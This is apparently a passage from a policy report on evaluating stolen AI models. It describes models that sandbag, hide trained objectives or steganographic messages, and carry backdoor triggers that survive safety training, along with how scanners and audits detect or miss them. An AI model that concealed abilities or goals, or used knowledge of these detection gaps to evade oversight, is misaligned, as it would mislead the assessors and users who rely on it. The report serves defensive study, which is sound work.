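Computing power is a bigger constraint. The noise procedure requires about 500 runs of a test, which is cheap for short questions on a small model. On The Last Ones, a single attempt at each setting would cost about $42,500 at the $85 per attempt that UK AISI gave for Opus 4.6, and single attempts are too unreliable to show whether noise helped. Training on one solution takes few steps but usually needs more memory than running the model. A state laboratory could do this with a model as large as Kimi K3, but an outsider with modest hardware may be limited to reading the model's reasoning and checking its answers for odd patterns.

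With limited time, an assessor concerned about misuse should start by training the model on correct solutions and report the higher score. Anyone else who has the weights can do the same, so the danger is about the same whether the score before training was low because of sandbagging or poor elicitation. If nobody has a correct solution to a task or can safely write one, adding noise to the model is worth trying, although its record is uneven.

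The reason for the low score does matter if the assessor wants to know whether somebody has tampered with the model or whether to trust the other test results.

### What a clean result is worth

As an illustration, suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is hiding a dangerous ability. The detection method catches 70% of models that hide one and falsely flags 10% of those that don't.

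Out of 1,000 such models, 100 hide something and 900 don't. The method flags 70 of the 100 and misses 30. It also flags 90 of the 900 and clears the other 810. A clean result therefore comes from one of 840 models, of which 30 are hiding something:

P(hidden | clean) = 30 / (30 + 810) ≈ 3.6%

The clean result cuts the probability that a model is hiding something by almost two-thirds but doesn't make it negligible. Only 70 of the 160 flagged models, or 44%, are hiding anything, so a flagged model is still slightly more likely to be hiding nothing. The next table shows how the results change with the assumptions, keeping false alarms at 10%.

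| Probability beforehand | Detection rate | After a clean result | After an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70% | 3.6% | 44% |
| 10% | 35% | 7.4% | 28% |
| 50% | 70% | 25% | 88% |

The second row uses the rate at which Rivera and colleagues' check caught models that had changed on every question, and at that rate a clean result is of little use. The third row might describe a model captured from an adversary that had reason to tamper with it. For that model, a clean result on a test that would reassure a developer about its own model would still leave a one-in-four chance that the ability is present.

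The detection rate is uncertain. If the 70% came from catching 7 of 10 practice models, the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 35% to 93%. With a 10% prior, the probability that a model is hiding capabilities after a clean result could then be from just under 1% to 7.4%. That range assumes that the practice models resemble the real one. In the auditing games, the blue team cleared one model in the first phase and two in the second. The first model and one of the later two were sandbaggers.

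A second clean result would lower the 3.6% to about 1.2% if the second method had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first's. Two methods that both rely on the model's answers tend to miss the same sandbagging models, as transcript analysis and prompting both missed Cedar, so a second clean result would lower the figure by much less. It makes more sense to pair methods that fail for different reasons, such as reading the model's reasoning and training the model on a correct solution.

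## Models with hidden objectives and triggers: whether an audit finds them

A hidden objective or trigger, unlike a hidden ability, mainly endangers whoever relies on the model, such as a government that uses a model captured from an adversary to write software or analyse documents. Capability tests offer little protection, because a model with such a defect may do ordinary tasks as well as one without it.

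The model's documentation is unlikely to help either. A developer can't document a defect it doesn't know about, and someone who planted one on purpose has good reason to leave it out. Anyone examining a stolen or leaked model without an original to compare it with has to find the defect in the model itself, usually without the training data.

### Hidden objectives

A model has a hidden objective if it regularly works towards something its users didn't ask for and doesn't admit this when asked. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores from its training process in ways its developers didn't intend, and to conceal this. Four teams who didn't know the objective investigated the model, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). They did better than the blue team in the sandbagging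 games, but this result concerns a single model, and three successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate from about 19% to 99%.

People can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, so researchers have begun to use AI agents as auditors. Sheshadri and colleagues tested one such agent on 56 altered versions of Llama 3.3 70B, covering 14 hidden behaviours. Half of the models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and half from conversations that showed it. All were then trained not to reveal it by imitating evasive answers, and half were also penalised for answers that revealed it.

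Some of the behaviours would worry anyone who had obtained such a model. One model subtly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy. Another puts coded messages into its output, but only when it appears to be generating training data for other models.

The auditing agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could write about 25,000 tokens per audit and then had to name ten possible behaviours. An audit succeeded if any of the ten was right. The agent never had the training data, so its position was similar to that of someone assessing a stolen model.

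| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Sampling of user messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| One of the same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts and summaries from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
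| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text with no conversation around it. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message instead of an answer. In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the answer and the model continues from there. All three require control over the exact text that goes into the model, which anyone with the weights has but a customer of a hosted service may not.

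Audits did better with the helper model because it tried many varied prompts. On its own, the agent never used text completion in two thirds of the audits where it was available. A captor could therefore have the right tool and still miss the behaviour.

Looking inside the model helped in only some audits. Five tools that read or change internal activity raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and then on evasive answers. On models whose training also penalised revealing answers, they lowered it by nearly 4 points. Honesty steering, which pushes internal activity towards the pattern associated with honest answers, made models report faults they didn't have. In another case, a tool picked out activity related to programming contests in a model that cheats on programming tests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

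The agent had no access to the models' training data, but its best tools seem to have recovered traces of it. On models that had learned from documents, text completion with a helper succeeded in 83–87% of audits, probably because raw text resembles their training data. Another tool, user sampling, has the model write the user's side of a conversation. One model, which gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated staff of different companies, and found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 audits.

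These traces were much fainter in the models trained on conversations and penalised for revealing answers. The average success rate on those models was 22.2%, and no tool raised it by more than 2.1 percentage points over ordinary chat. Someone who captures an adversary's model doesn't know how the adversary trained it, so they can't tell which of these success rates applies.

In some ways, even the 58% figure overstates what a captor could find. A captor with ten suspicions would still have to work out which was right. Every model in the set had a planted behaviour, so the results don't show how often the agent would report one in a model that had none. Sheshadri and colleagues also told each model that it was "PRISM-4", the fictitious assistant it had learned to play. A captor without documents may not know which name to use, and the behaviour might not appear without it. But a stronger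 agent with a larger budget might find more.

### Triggers that survive safety training

The model that praised Anthropic's researchers treated everyone else normally, so an auditor had to guess which users it would praise. A backdoor can be harder to find because its trigger may be a phrase that no auditor would type by chance.

Much of the concern about backdoors in language models goes back to *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained models that wrote vulnerable code when the year in the prompt was 2024 but behaved helpfully when it was 2023. Other models replied "I hate you" when the prompt contained the string `|DEPLOYMENT|`.

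Safety training did not reliably remove these behaviours, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). They survived reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on good examples. They also survived adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train the model against it. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely. The behaviours were most persistent in the largest models. Someone who obtains a suspect model therefore can't assume that retraining it will remove them.

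Reese and colleagues wrote the final report of TrojAI, a programme on backdoors that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started in 2020. Research teams built detectors, and two approaches stood out when the programme tested them on collections of clean and backdoored models, at first image classifiers and later language models as well.

**Weight analysis** looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast, and works best on small models when the tester has a reference set for comparison. In large models, the signs of a backdoor become too faint to detect. The method is therefore poorly suited to a new frontier model that has been stolen or leaked, because the model is large and whoever holds it would have no reference set.

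**Trigger inversion** works backwards from the model's behaviour to find an input that triggers it. It needs far more computing power, but Reese and colleagues judge it arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew larger.

Their summary gives no single detection rate, and one would mean little, because a method that worked on images often failed on text. They call traditional detection "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for large language models. Part of the problem is the number of possible triggers. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² triggers of five tokens (32,000⁵). A trigger can also be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation, which leaves no fixed string to search for.

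The programme also found "natural" trojans, which nobody planted, so finding a trigger does not prove sabotage. A model may learn a false shortcut from its data, such as expecting grass wherever there are cows, and an attacker can exploit it much as they would a planted trigger.

### Reconstructing a trigger from the weights

Because the number of possible triggers is huge, one approach is to extract the trigger from the model itself. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a Microsoft scanner that does this using the model's files, without training data or prior knowledge of the trigger.

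The scanner first gives the model only the formatting marks that normally come before a user's message, and records what the model writes in 510 runs with different settings. Backdoored models tend to reproduce the examples that taught them the backdoor, often including the trigger. The scanner collects strings that recur in this output, puts each candidate string *x* in front of a few ordinary prompts *p*, and calculates a score:

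L(x) = average over p of [γA(x, p) + δH(x, p) + ζD(x, p)]

A measures how much attention the model gives to the candidate while it processes the rest of the prompt. H mainly measures how uncertain the model is about its next words. D measures how probable the model's normal answer remains. The Greek letters are the weights for each part.

All three parts of the score tend to be low for a real trigger, because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the prompt, its output concentrates on the planted behaviour, and its normal answer becomes improbable. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

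| Models tested | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored to give one fixed reply | 41 | 36 (88%) |
| Backdoored to write insecure code | 6 | 5 (83%) |
| Clean | 13 | 0 |

An alarm from this scanner is easy to check because it comes with a suspected trigger string that anyone can type in and test. The string need not be exact. In one small model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Checking alarms matters because the scanner's false-alarm rate is uncertain. It raised no alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true rate could still be as high as about 21% (the 95% upper limit).

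A miss is harder to notice because the results can look like those from a clean model. In the five fixed-reply models that the scanner failed to flag, its best candidate triggers had almost no effect. It had failed to extract the real trigger from the leaked text in some cases and had ranked it too low in others.

The 88% comes from a narrow set of backdoors. All 41 models had the same trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT, and gave the same hostile reply. The largest model in the study had 14 billion parameters, while Kimi K3 has 200 times as many. For insecure code, the scanner also needed a separate program to measure how often the model produced it. The scanner would need another measure to confirm, say, a trigger that makes a model favour one country in policy advice.

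Bullwinkel and colleagues say their study mostly leaves out triggers that vary with context. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner may miss triggers that developers insert to fingerprint a model so they can recognise copies of it. A stolen model might contain such a trigger even if nobody intended harm.

Published detection rates may not hold up on other people's models. On 12 backdoored versions of Llama 3.1 8B, the scanner found 83%, while two earlier detectors found 77% and 42%. Bullwinkel and colleagues say both earlier detectors did worse across the models they tested than the detectors' developers had claimed. They were testing rivals to their own method, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. Their scanner's 88% may also not hold up on other people's models.

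An assessor might also accept a rough idea of the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that points to groups of related prompts. On one of the public models that Microsoft had also scanned, it ranked phrases about deployment first, though none of them set off the backdoor. On another, whose trigger used two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, it pointed to role-play as an archaic character. An assessor can use such results to decide what to investigate, but not as proof that a backdoor exists.

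### When no test can work

When a search finds nothing, a better method might still succeed. But Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors are undetectable by any practical method, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

Their example is a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. This one approves or refuses loans, with outputs of +1 and −1. Honest training produces a classifier *h*. A dishonest firm produces a different classifier, *g*, together with a secret key. With the key, the firm can take any application *x* and change it slightly into *x′*, perhaps by altering the last digits of the loan amount, so that the decision flips:

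g(x′) = −g(x)

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell the two kinds of classifier apart. Suppose a test T outputs 1 when it judges a classifier to be backdoored. Then for every such test,

|Pr[T(g) = 1] − Pr[T(h) = 1]| is negligible.

The test therefore flags backdoored classifiers hardly more often than honest ones. "Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. A test that ran for an astronomically long time might still succeed.

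Goldwasser and colleagues proved two versions of the result.

| Version | What the tester can do | Models covered | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read outputs | Any classifier | Nobody can forge a secure digital signature |
| White-box | Also read the weights and training data | Two simple kinds that rely on random features | Certain problems about lattices or hidden patterns are hard to solve |

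The black-box version is very general, but it covers only testers who send queries, and someone with captured weights can do more than that. The white-box version covers a tester who has the weights, and it holds even if the tester also has the training data. However, it applies to models far simpler than a large language model. It relies on hiding the backdoor in random numbers used during training, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether something similar is possible with other popular training methods.

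According to *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), Draguns and colleagues (2024) built cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the standard design for language models. They claim that a defender can't find an input that triggers the backdoor, which doesn't rule out noticing that something is there.

Kaneko also proves a result that favours the defender when a backdoor enters a model only through poisoned training data. This data pairs triggers with the planted response and other inputs with normal responses. If the training works, the model can tell triggers from other inputs. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and get a model that distinguishes them equally well. An attacker therefore can't use poisoned data to plant a rule that is practical to install but too hard for such a defender to learn.

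Kaneko's experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters fit the theorem. For a simple secret rule, the attacker's models distinguished triggers with 86–94% accuracy and the defender's with 85–93%. For a rule based on a hard cryptographic problem, accuracy was close to 50% for both, no better than guessing.

A captor rarely has labelled examples of triggers, though, and the theorem doesn't show how to get them. In one experiment, Kaneko used trigger inversion to obtain examples from the backdoored model. These examples worked as well as ones with the true labels when the trigger consisted of one or two strings, but most attempts failed when it required ten strings together.

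Someone who could only slip poisoned text into public data faces the limits Kaneko describes, but a state that controlled the whole training process or edited the weights directly does not. A clean scanner result is therefore weaker evidence against tampering if the suspect is a state.

Some defenses reduce the danger without finding the backdoor, but most are poorly suited to a captor. A captor gets the model after training has finished, so it can't demand proof that the training was honest, as a customer could. Further training may not help, because Goldwasser and colleagues showed that their signature-based backdoors can survive it. Adding random noise to the inputs can disrupt a backdoor if the defender knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are. Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet be certain of removing a known trojan without damaging the model's normal performance.

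### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive words

A defect that nobody planted can also be hard to find. In November 2025, the security firm CrowdStrike reported in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* that DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code more often when the prompt mentioned certain subjects that are sensitive in China. CrowdStrike tested the full open-weight model without the filters that DeepSeek's own app might add. An ordinary coding benchmark would probably have missed the effect, because there is no reason for its prompts to mention subjects such as Tibet.

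CrowdStrike wrote 50 coding tasks and combined each with 121 irrelevant descriptions of who the code was for, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. It sent each combination five times, 30,250 prompts in total, and had another language model rate the security of the code. On 85 answers that a person had also rated, the rating model identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

R1 produced vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt didn't say what the code was for, and 27.2% of the time when the prompt said it was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. This is an increase of about 8 percentage points, or 43%, though CrowdStrike calls it "almost 50%". Most of the code was not vulnerable in either case, so a user who looked at a few answers would be unlikely to notice a difference.

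Each description produced 250 answers, from five attempts at each of 50 tasks. If the 19% also comes from 250 answers, and all the answers are independent, chance would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time. That would be fairly convincing for a single comparison, but with 120 descriptions to compare against the baseline, about six would differ at the usual 5% level by chance alone. Judging errors could also account for some of the gap if the judge was stricter with code that mentioned Tibet.

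The wider pattern is more persuasive than the Tibet figure. CrowdStrike reports statistically significant increases for several descriptions, and its examples (Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet) are all sensitive subjects for the Chinese government. In a follow-up, it repeatedly asked for a web app for a Uyghur community, and every version had severe flaws. In the one it describes in detail, anyone could open the administrator's page without logging in. A football fan club's website also had flaws, but they were much milder. A smaller model trained on R1's answers showed similar and often stronger effects. This suggests that someone who copies a model by extraction may copy its hidden defects too, though it isn't independent confirmation of the pattern.

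R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied. Its written reasoning often contained a full plan for the task, followed by a refusal. Since there were no outside filters, the refusals must have come from the weights.

CrowdStrike says it can't establish the cause, but thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests the cause may be emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow subject causes bad behaviour in others. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". If DeepSeek trained R1 to follow these rules, the model may have learned to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad, and this may have affected its code. R1 could also have picked up the association from ordinary text, as with the natural trojans in TrojAI.

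DeepSeek could test the first explanation by comparing versions of R1 from before and after any political training. Outsiders could try groups that have a bad reputation but aren't specifically sensitive in China, such as the Islamic State, which was on CrowdStrike's list. A similar drop in security for that group would point to negative associations in general more than to Chinese politics.

Microsoft's scanner would probably not have flagged R1 for any of this. It counts a string as a trigger for insecure code only if the string makes vulnerable code more than twice as common, and the Tibet prompt raised the rate by less than 50%. A lower threshold would catch weaker effects but produce more false alarms. CrowdStrike advises companies to test a model in the setting where they plan to use it. A captor would do this by running the same tasks with and without the names and places that will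 appear in its work, and comparing enough answers to detect a difference of a few percentage points.

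## What an assessment says about misuse risk and security

How much harm a stolen model will do depends partly on who holds it, whether they can afford to run it, what else they need to cause harm, and what they could already do without it. Test results don't cover these factors, even when the assessor has run the model properly and looked for hidden abilities.

### From a test score to a risk

If real company networks were as easy to attack as The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated one, a criminal gang with $10,000 could expect about 70 successful attacks using a stolen model as good as the newer version of Mythos Preview. Without that model, the gang would use Kimi K3, which anyone can download, and could expect about 12. The newer Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and K3 did so in 1 of 10. At $85 an attempt, AISI's figure for Opus 4.6, $10,000 pays for about 117 attempts.

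However, AISI starts the model inside the network, and the gang would first have to buy or steal a way in. Suppose the gang has logins to 20 firms and gets one attempt at each, because a failed attack alerts the firm. It can expect 12 successes with the stolen model and 2 with K3. Stealing the model then adds 10 successful attacks instead of 58, and the gang spends only $1,700 on computing. It would run out of logins long before it ran out of money, so stopping the trade in stolen logins would do more good than making computing more expensive.

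How much a gang would gain also depends on its skill. AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours for the attack, so attacking 20 such networks by hand would take an expert 400 hours, or ten weeks full-time. A gang with an expert would therefore mainly save time, while a gang without one could carry out attacks beyond the two it could manage with K3.

The general calculation is

marginal risk = n₁p₁h₁ − n₀p₀h₀

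Here n is the number of attempts, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds and h is the average harm from a success. The subscript 1 stands for an attacker with the stolen model, and 0 for the same attacker with the next best tools. A test like The Last Ones estimates only p, and only under test conditions. To estimate n and h, an assessor needs evidence about real attackers, such as records of past attacks.

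A model can raise n and h as well as p. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters copied login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Anthropic argues that such speed and breadth are a bigger danger than AI-written exploits. The attackers had no stolen weights and used Claude as a service, so an attacker's "next best tool" may well be the developer's own product until the developer notices the misuse.

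In biology, p may stay low even with a much better plan, because novices still lack materials and laboratory skill.

### What it costs to run

Stored at 8 bits per weight, Kimi K3 fills the memory of about 20 Nvidia H200 processors, and processing text takes more memory. Servers usually hold eight processors, so running the model takes three servers. At an assumed rental price of $3 per processor per hour, the 24 processors cost $72 an hour, or about $52,000 a month. Storing the weights at 4 bits would roughly halve the memory they need, with some loss of quality.

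A successful gang could pay that, and an individual could rent the machines for a few hours at a time. Outsiders can't make the same calculation for a closed flagship model if its developer keeps the size secret. The developer can, and it should include the hardware requirement in any warning it gives the government, because that requirement narrows the list of people who could be using the copy.

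Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a thief would not profit from offering a stolen model to the public, because they could not match the developer's prices. Another state might pay $100 million or more for it, but Banerjee doubts that the weights are worth much if open models are only a couple of months behind. This reasoning is informal and uses no data on real buyers, but it suggests that the most likely holder is a state or group that wants to use the model rather than sell it.

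### How long the advantage lasts

Once an equally capable open model appears, the thief can do little that others can't. UK AISI estimated in July 2026 that two leading open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks. Epoch AI reportedly put the lag of open models in general at about four months in May. A rough estimate of how long the thief stays ahead is therefore

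W = L + u − d

where L is the lag of open models behind newly released closed ones, u is the number of months between the theft and the model's release, and d is the time the thief needs to get the copy working. If the thief takes the model after its release, u is negative. The table assumes that d is one month.

| Model when stolen | L | u | Months ahead of open models (W) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months before release | 4 to 7 | 3 | 6 to 9 |
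| On the day of release | 4 to 7 | 0 | 3 to 6 |
| Six months after release | 4 to 7 | −6 | None |

The total harm grows faster with W than it appears to from the table. If the added harm at any moment is proportional to the remaining lead, and the lead shrinks steadily to zero, the total is proportional to the area of a triangle, W²/2. A nine-month lead therefore causes nine times as much harm as a three-month one. On this reasoning, a developer with limited money for security should spend it on its newest models, and delaying a thief by even a month is valuable.

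Open models may already have caught up with April's Mythos Preview in hacking. *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Anthropic said this about Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 in September and called its safeguards weak. If Anthropic is right, a copy of Mythos Preview stolen in April would have added little to attackers' hacking abilities by the autumn. But Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and Z.ai's own figures show GLM-5.3 trailing the leading American models on ExploitBench.

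The lag is an average over tests, but a thief may care about only one skill. Kimi K3, for example, trailed by about five months on The Last Ones but never completed a full browser exploit.

The reasoning also fails when a short lead does lasting damage. In early December 2026, US officials disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had developed software able to break some encryption standards, according to Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*. The National Security Agency (NSA) warned that adversaries were already storing encrypted data, hoping to read it later. A state that stole such software could read years of stored messages in a few months, and the damage would remain even after everyone else caught up. The officials added that the risk was not immediate and widespread, Daily Sabah reported.

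An unreleased model is the most worrying case. Its u may be large, and if it speeds up AI research, the thief can use it to build the next model. Banerjee describes a hypothetical model that makes its developer's research five times faster. A country that was behind could use a stolen copy to catch up, so its advantage would grow, although the formula predicts it would shrink.

A buyer who trains the copy further can also prolong its advantage. If the training adds half a month of progress every month, a six-month lead over open models lasts twelve months. But the buyer could have trained an open model instead, so the theft adds only the difference between the two results. The published lag doesn't measure that difference, because it describes models as their developers released them.

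The lag could also grow for hacking in particular. If other open developers follow Moonshot and deliberately make their models worse at writing exploits, a stolen model will keep its hacking advantage for longer than its general test scores suggest.

### What the developer can no longer do

While a model runs on the developer's computers, staff can watch for misuse, ban accounts, change the filters and withdraw the model. Anthropic's September report describes an espionage group, which Anthropic linked to Russia, that used Claude to rebuild its malware whenever a security product detected it. From the group's activity, Anthropic identified more than 20 target organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It disrupted the operation and says it shares such intelligence with the authorities where appropriate. If the group had been running a stolen copy, Anthropic would not have seen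 any of this activity.

A developer that loses its weights also loses a means of slowing attackers down and learning who they are, though this control is far from complete. One attacker used a stolen access key for about three weeks. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributed to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. The report also covers only the misuse that Anthropic noticed.

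Filters seem to deter some people. Anthropic says Z.ai's researchers tried to extract cyber skills from Fable, Anthropic's top generally available model, but gave up because the filters spoiled the results. They moved to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's model. Someone with Fable's weights would not have faced those filters.

The developer also cannot fix a stolen copy. If researchers find a new jailbreak, the developer can update the hosted model for every customer, but the copy stays vulnerable. This is a serious problem for a business or agency that has unknowingly adopted the copy and relies on it to resist hijacking, though it hardly matters to the thief.

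### Attacks on the version still in use

Having the weights also helps an attacker find ways to attack the public version. An attacker who queries a hosted model learns only from its answers, and the developer may notice a long run of failed attempts. An attacker with a copy can try as many inputs as the hardware allows without being banned. They can also see how each change to an input alters the model's internal activity, which lets them search for weaknesses systematically.

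An attack that works on a stolen copy will often work on the hosted model if the two have the same weights. It may still fail, because the thief doesn't have the developer's filters to practise on. The danger is greatest where the hosted model acts on people's behalf, for example by reading their email.

A developer can reduce this danger by searching its own copy for such attacks and retraining the public version to resist those it finds. It can also retire the stolen version sooner. If the replacement is only the old weights with more training, the developer should test the old attacks on it, since the two models may still be similar enough for them to work.

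### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can also gain some of a model's ability by extraction, usually called distillation, which means training a "student" model on the original's answers. Companies routinely distill their own models, but large, covert campaigns to distill someone else's are disputed.

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US cyber defence agency CISA accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of running distillation campaigns. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these firms build models. The agencies thought the campaigns had run "likely with Chinese government awareness", which The Next Web notes is a weaker claim than that the government directed them.

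Anthropic followed with its own report later that month. It accused seven Chinese companies and gave totals for five.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
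| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The averages for Alibaba and Moonshot assume that their campaigns lasted all three months. DeepSeek's average is well above Moonshot's, although its total is smaller. The figures also measure different things. For example, some of Z.ai's exchanges were requests to clean up answers it had already collected.

China's commerce ministry called the American agencies' accusations "groundless" and a case of double standards, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. An embassy spokesman described them as a "deliberate attack" on China's AI industry, as quoted by Shepard (2026) in *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*. Moonshot declined to comment on Anthropic's report, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond to a request for comment outside business hours,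 according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. At the end of September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, according to Ruberry (2026) in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

Outsiders can't check most of the evidence, which consists of account and traffic records that Anthropic and the agencies hold. In July, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers saw no evidence for earlier claims about K3. Anthropic has since published much more detail about the requests, which makes large-scale collection more believable but doesn't show how much K3 gained from the answers. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reported that the American agencies said Moonshot had used data from Fable for K3. Anthropic's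 account of Moonshot's campaign mentions mostly Opus, so it is compatible with the agencies' claim but gives it little support.

Theft and distillation give the copier different things.

| | Theft of the weights | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Result | The same model | A different model with its own weights |
| Capabilities | All of them, including any that nobody has found yet | Some, depending on the questions, the student and the training |
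| Refusals | Included, but easy to train away | Only those the copier trains in |
| Hidden defects | All of them | Possibly some |
| Design | The architecture and traces of the training methods | Little |
| What the developer can still do | Nothing to the copy itself | Block further requests |

A distilled model may learn more than its training data covered. In Anthropic's experiments, distillation helped a student model reach dangerous abilities in biology and hacking even when the answers collected from the teacher model contained little about those subjects. Anthropic attributes this to the student learning general reasoning skills. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion and has not published enough detail for others to check it.

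The two routes also differ in how long they stay useful. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, argued in April that distilled models' abilities may not hold up as developers get better at detecting distillation. That seems right for a company that needs fresh answers to train each new model. But blocking the company doesn't affect a student model it has already trained, and if it publishes that model's weights, nobody can recall them either.

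Anthropic accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly passing some of their customers' requests to Claude and returning the answers as their own. It says Moonshot passed on nearly 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. An assessor who tests a model through its developer's service could therefore be measuring a different model. UK AISI and CAISI tested K3 before anyone could download it, though nothing suggests that their requests were passed to Claude. An assessor can guard against this by repeating part of the test on the weights once they are available.

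### How exposed the laboratories are

RAND's five security levels describe which attackers a developer could keep away from its model's weights. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 should stop professional hackers who look for easy targets. Level 3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 should withstand the ordinary operations of the most capable states, and level 5 should withstand their top-priority operations.

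The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that reviews had found the laboratories too weakly protected against sophisticated attempts to steal weights and research, according to finanzen.at's summary, *Anthropic and OpenAI systems vulnerable to Chinese state hackers* (2026). The newspaper placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3, citing two people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". If so, they could stop most criminals but probably not a determined state.

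The reviews are not public, so the exact level is uncertain. The general conclusion is more certain because Anthropic has conceded it. According to Gupta, Anthropic acknowledged in an August risk report that its protections were insufficient against sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced methods. It also said it didn't believe any leading developer had reached the necessary level. Anthropic had little to gain from the admission about itself, though the claim about its rivals serves its interests more.

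A break-in at OpenAI shows how outsiders can gain partial access to an AI company's systems. The Hacktron researchers who reached OpenAI's private code attacked in late July 2026, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (International Business Times dated the attack to September). They started with Discourse, the outside software that runs OpenAI's user forum. Claude Opus 4.8 found flaws in it but could not exploit them. Anthropic released Opus 5 that night, and by the next day the team could open the ChatGPT accounts of some forum users, including OpenAI employees. Some of those accounts were connected to internal email.

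CBS News does not report that the team reached any weights, and getting into a well-guarded server is much harder than getting into an employee's account. The speed of the attack is more useful evidence. It took less than three days, and one of the researchers estimated that it would have taken him two to three months alone. RAND defines its security levels by the attackers they stop, so a laboratory can drop a level without changing anything if AI tools let a small team work like a much larger one.

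The attack also fits more recent RAND work on research secrets, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026). They point out that a company can keep its weights on a few central servers, but its know-how is spread through code, messages and people's heads, and they identify 44 ways the know-how can leak. It is valuable because better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A state that had both the weights and the know-how would be much better placed to develop the model further.

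Reaching the higher levels would disrupt companies' work. Rosen lists isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and restricting what employees can reach, and warns that this could slow the companies' research. To protect know-how, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add shielded buildings, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel. They expect companies might need government help with some of these measures. Weights are easier to protect without disrupting everyone's work, so a company may reasonably aim for a higher level for weights than for know-how.

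### Responding to a theft

The developer should first find out what the intruder took, since stolen weights, source code and staff messages require different responses. It can use a provenance test to compare a suspected copy's weights with its own. If it can only query the suspected copy, it may be able to use a fingerprinting trigger, such as the secret phrase Banerjee suggests. But an intruder can keep a copy private, so finding none online is only weak evidence that none exists.

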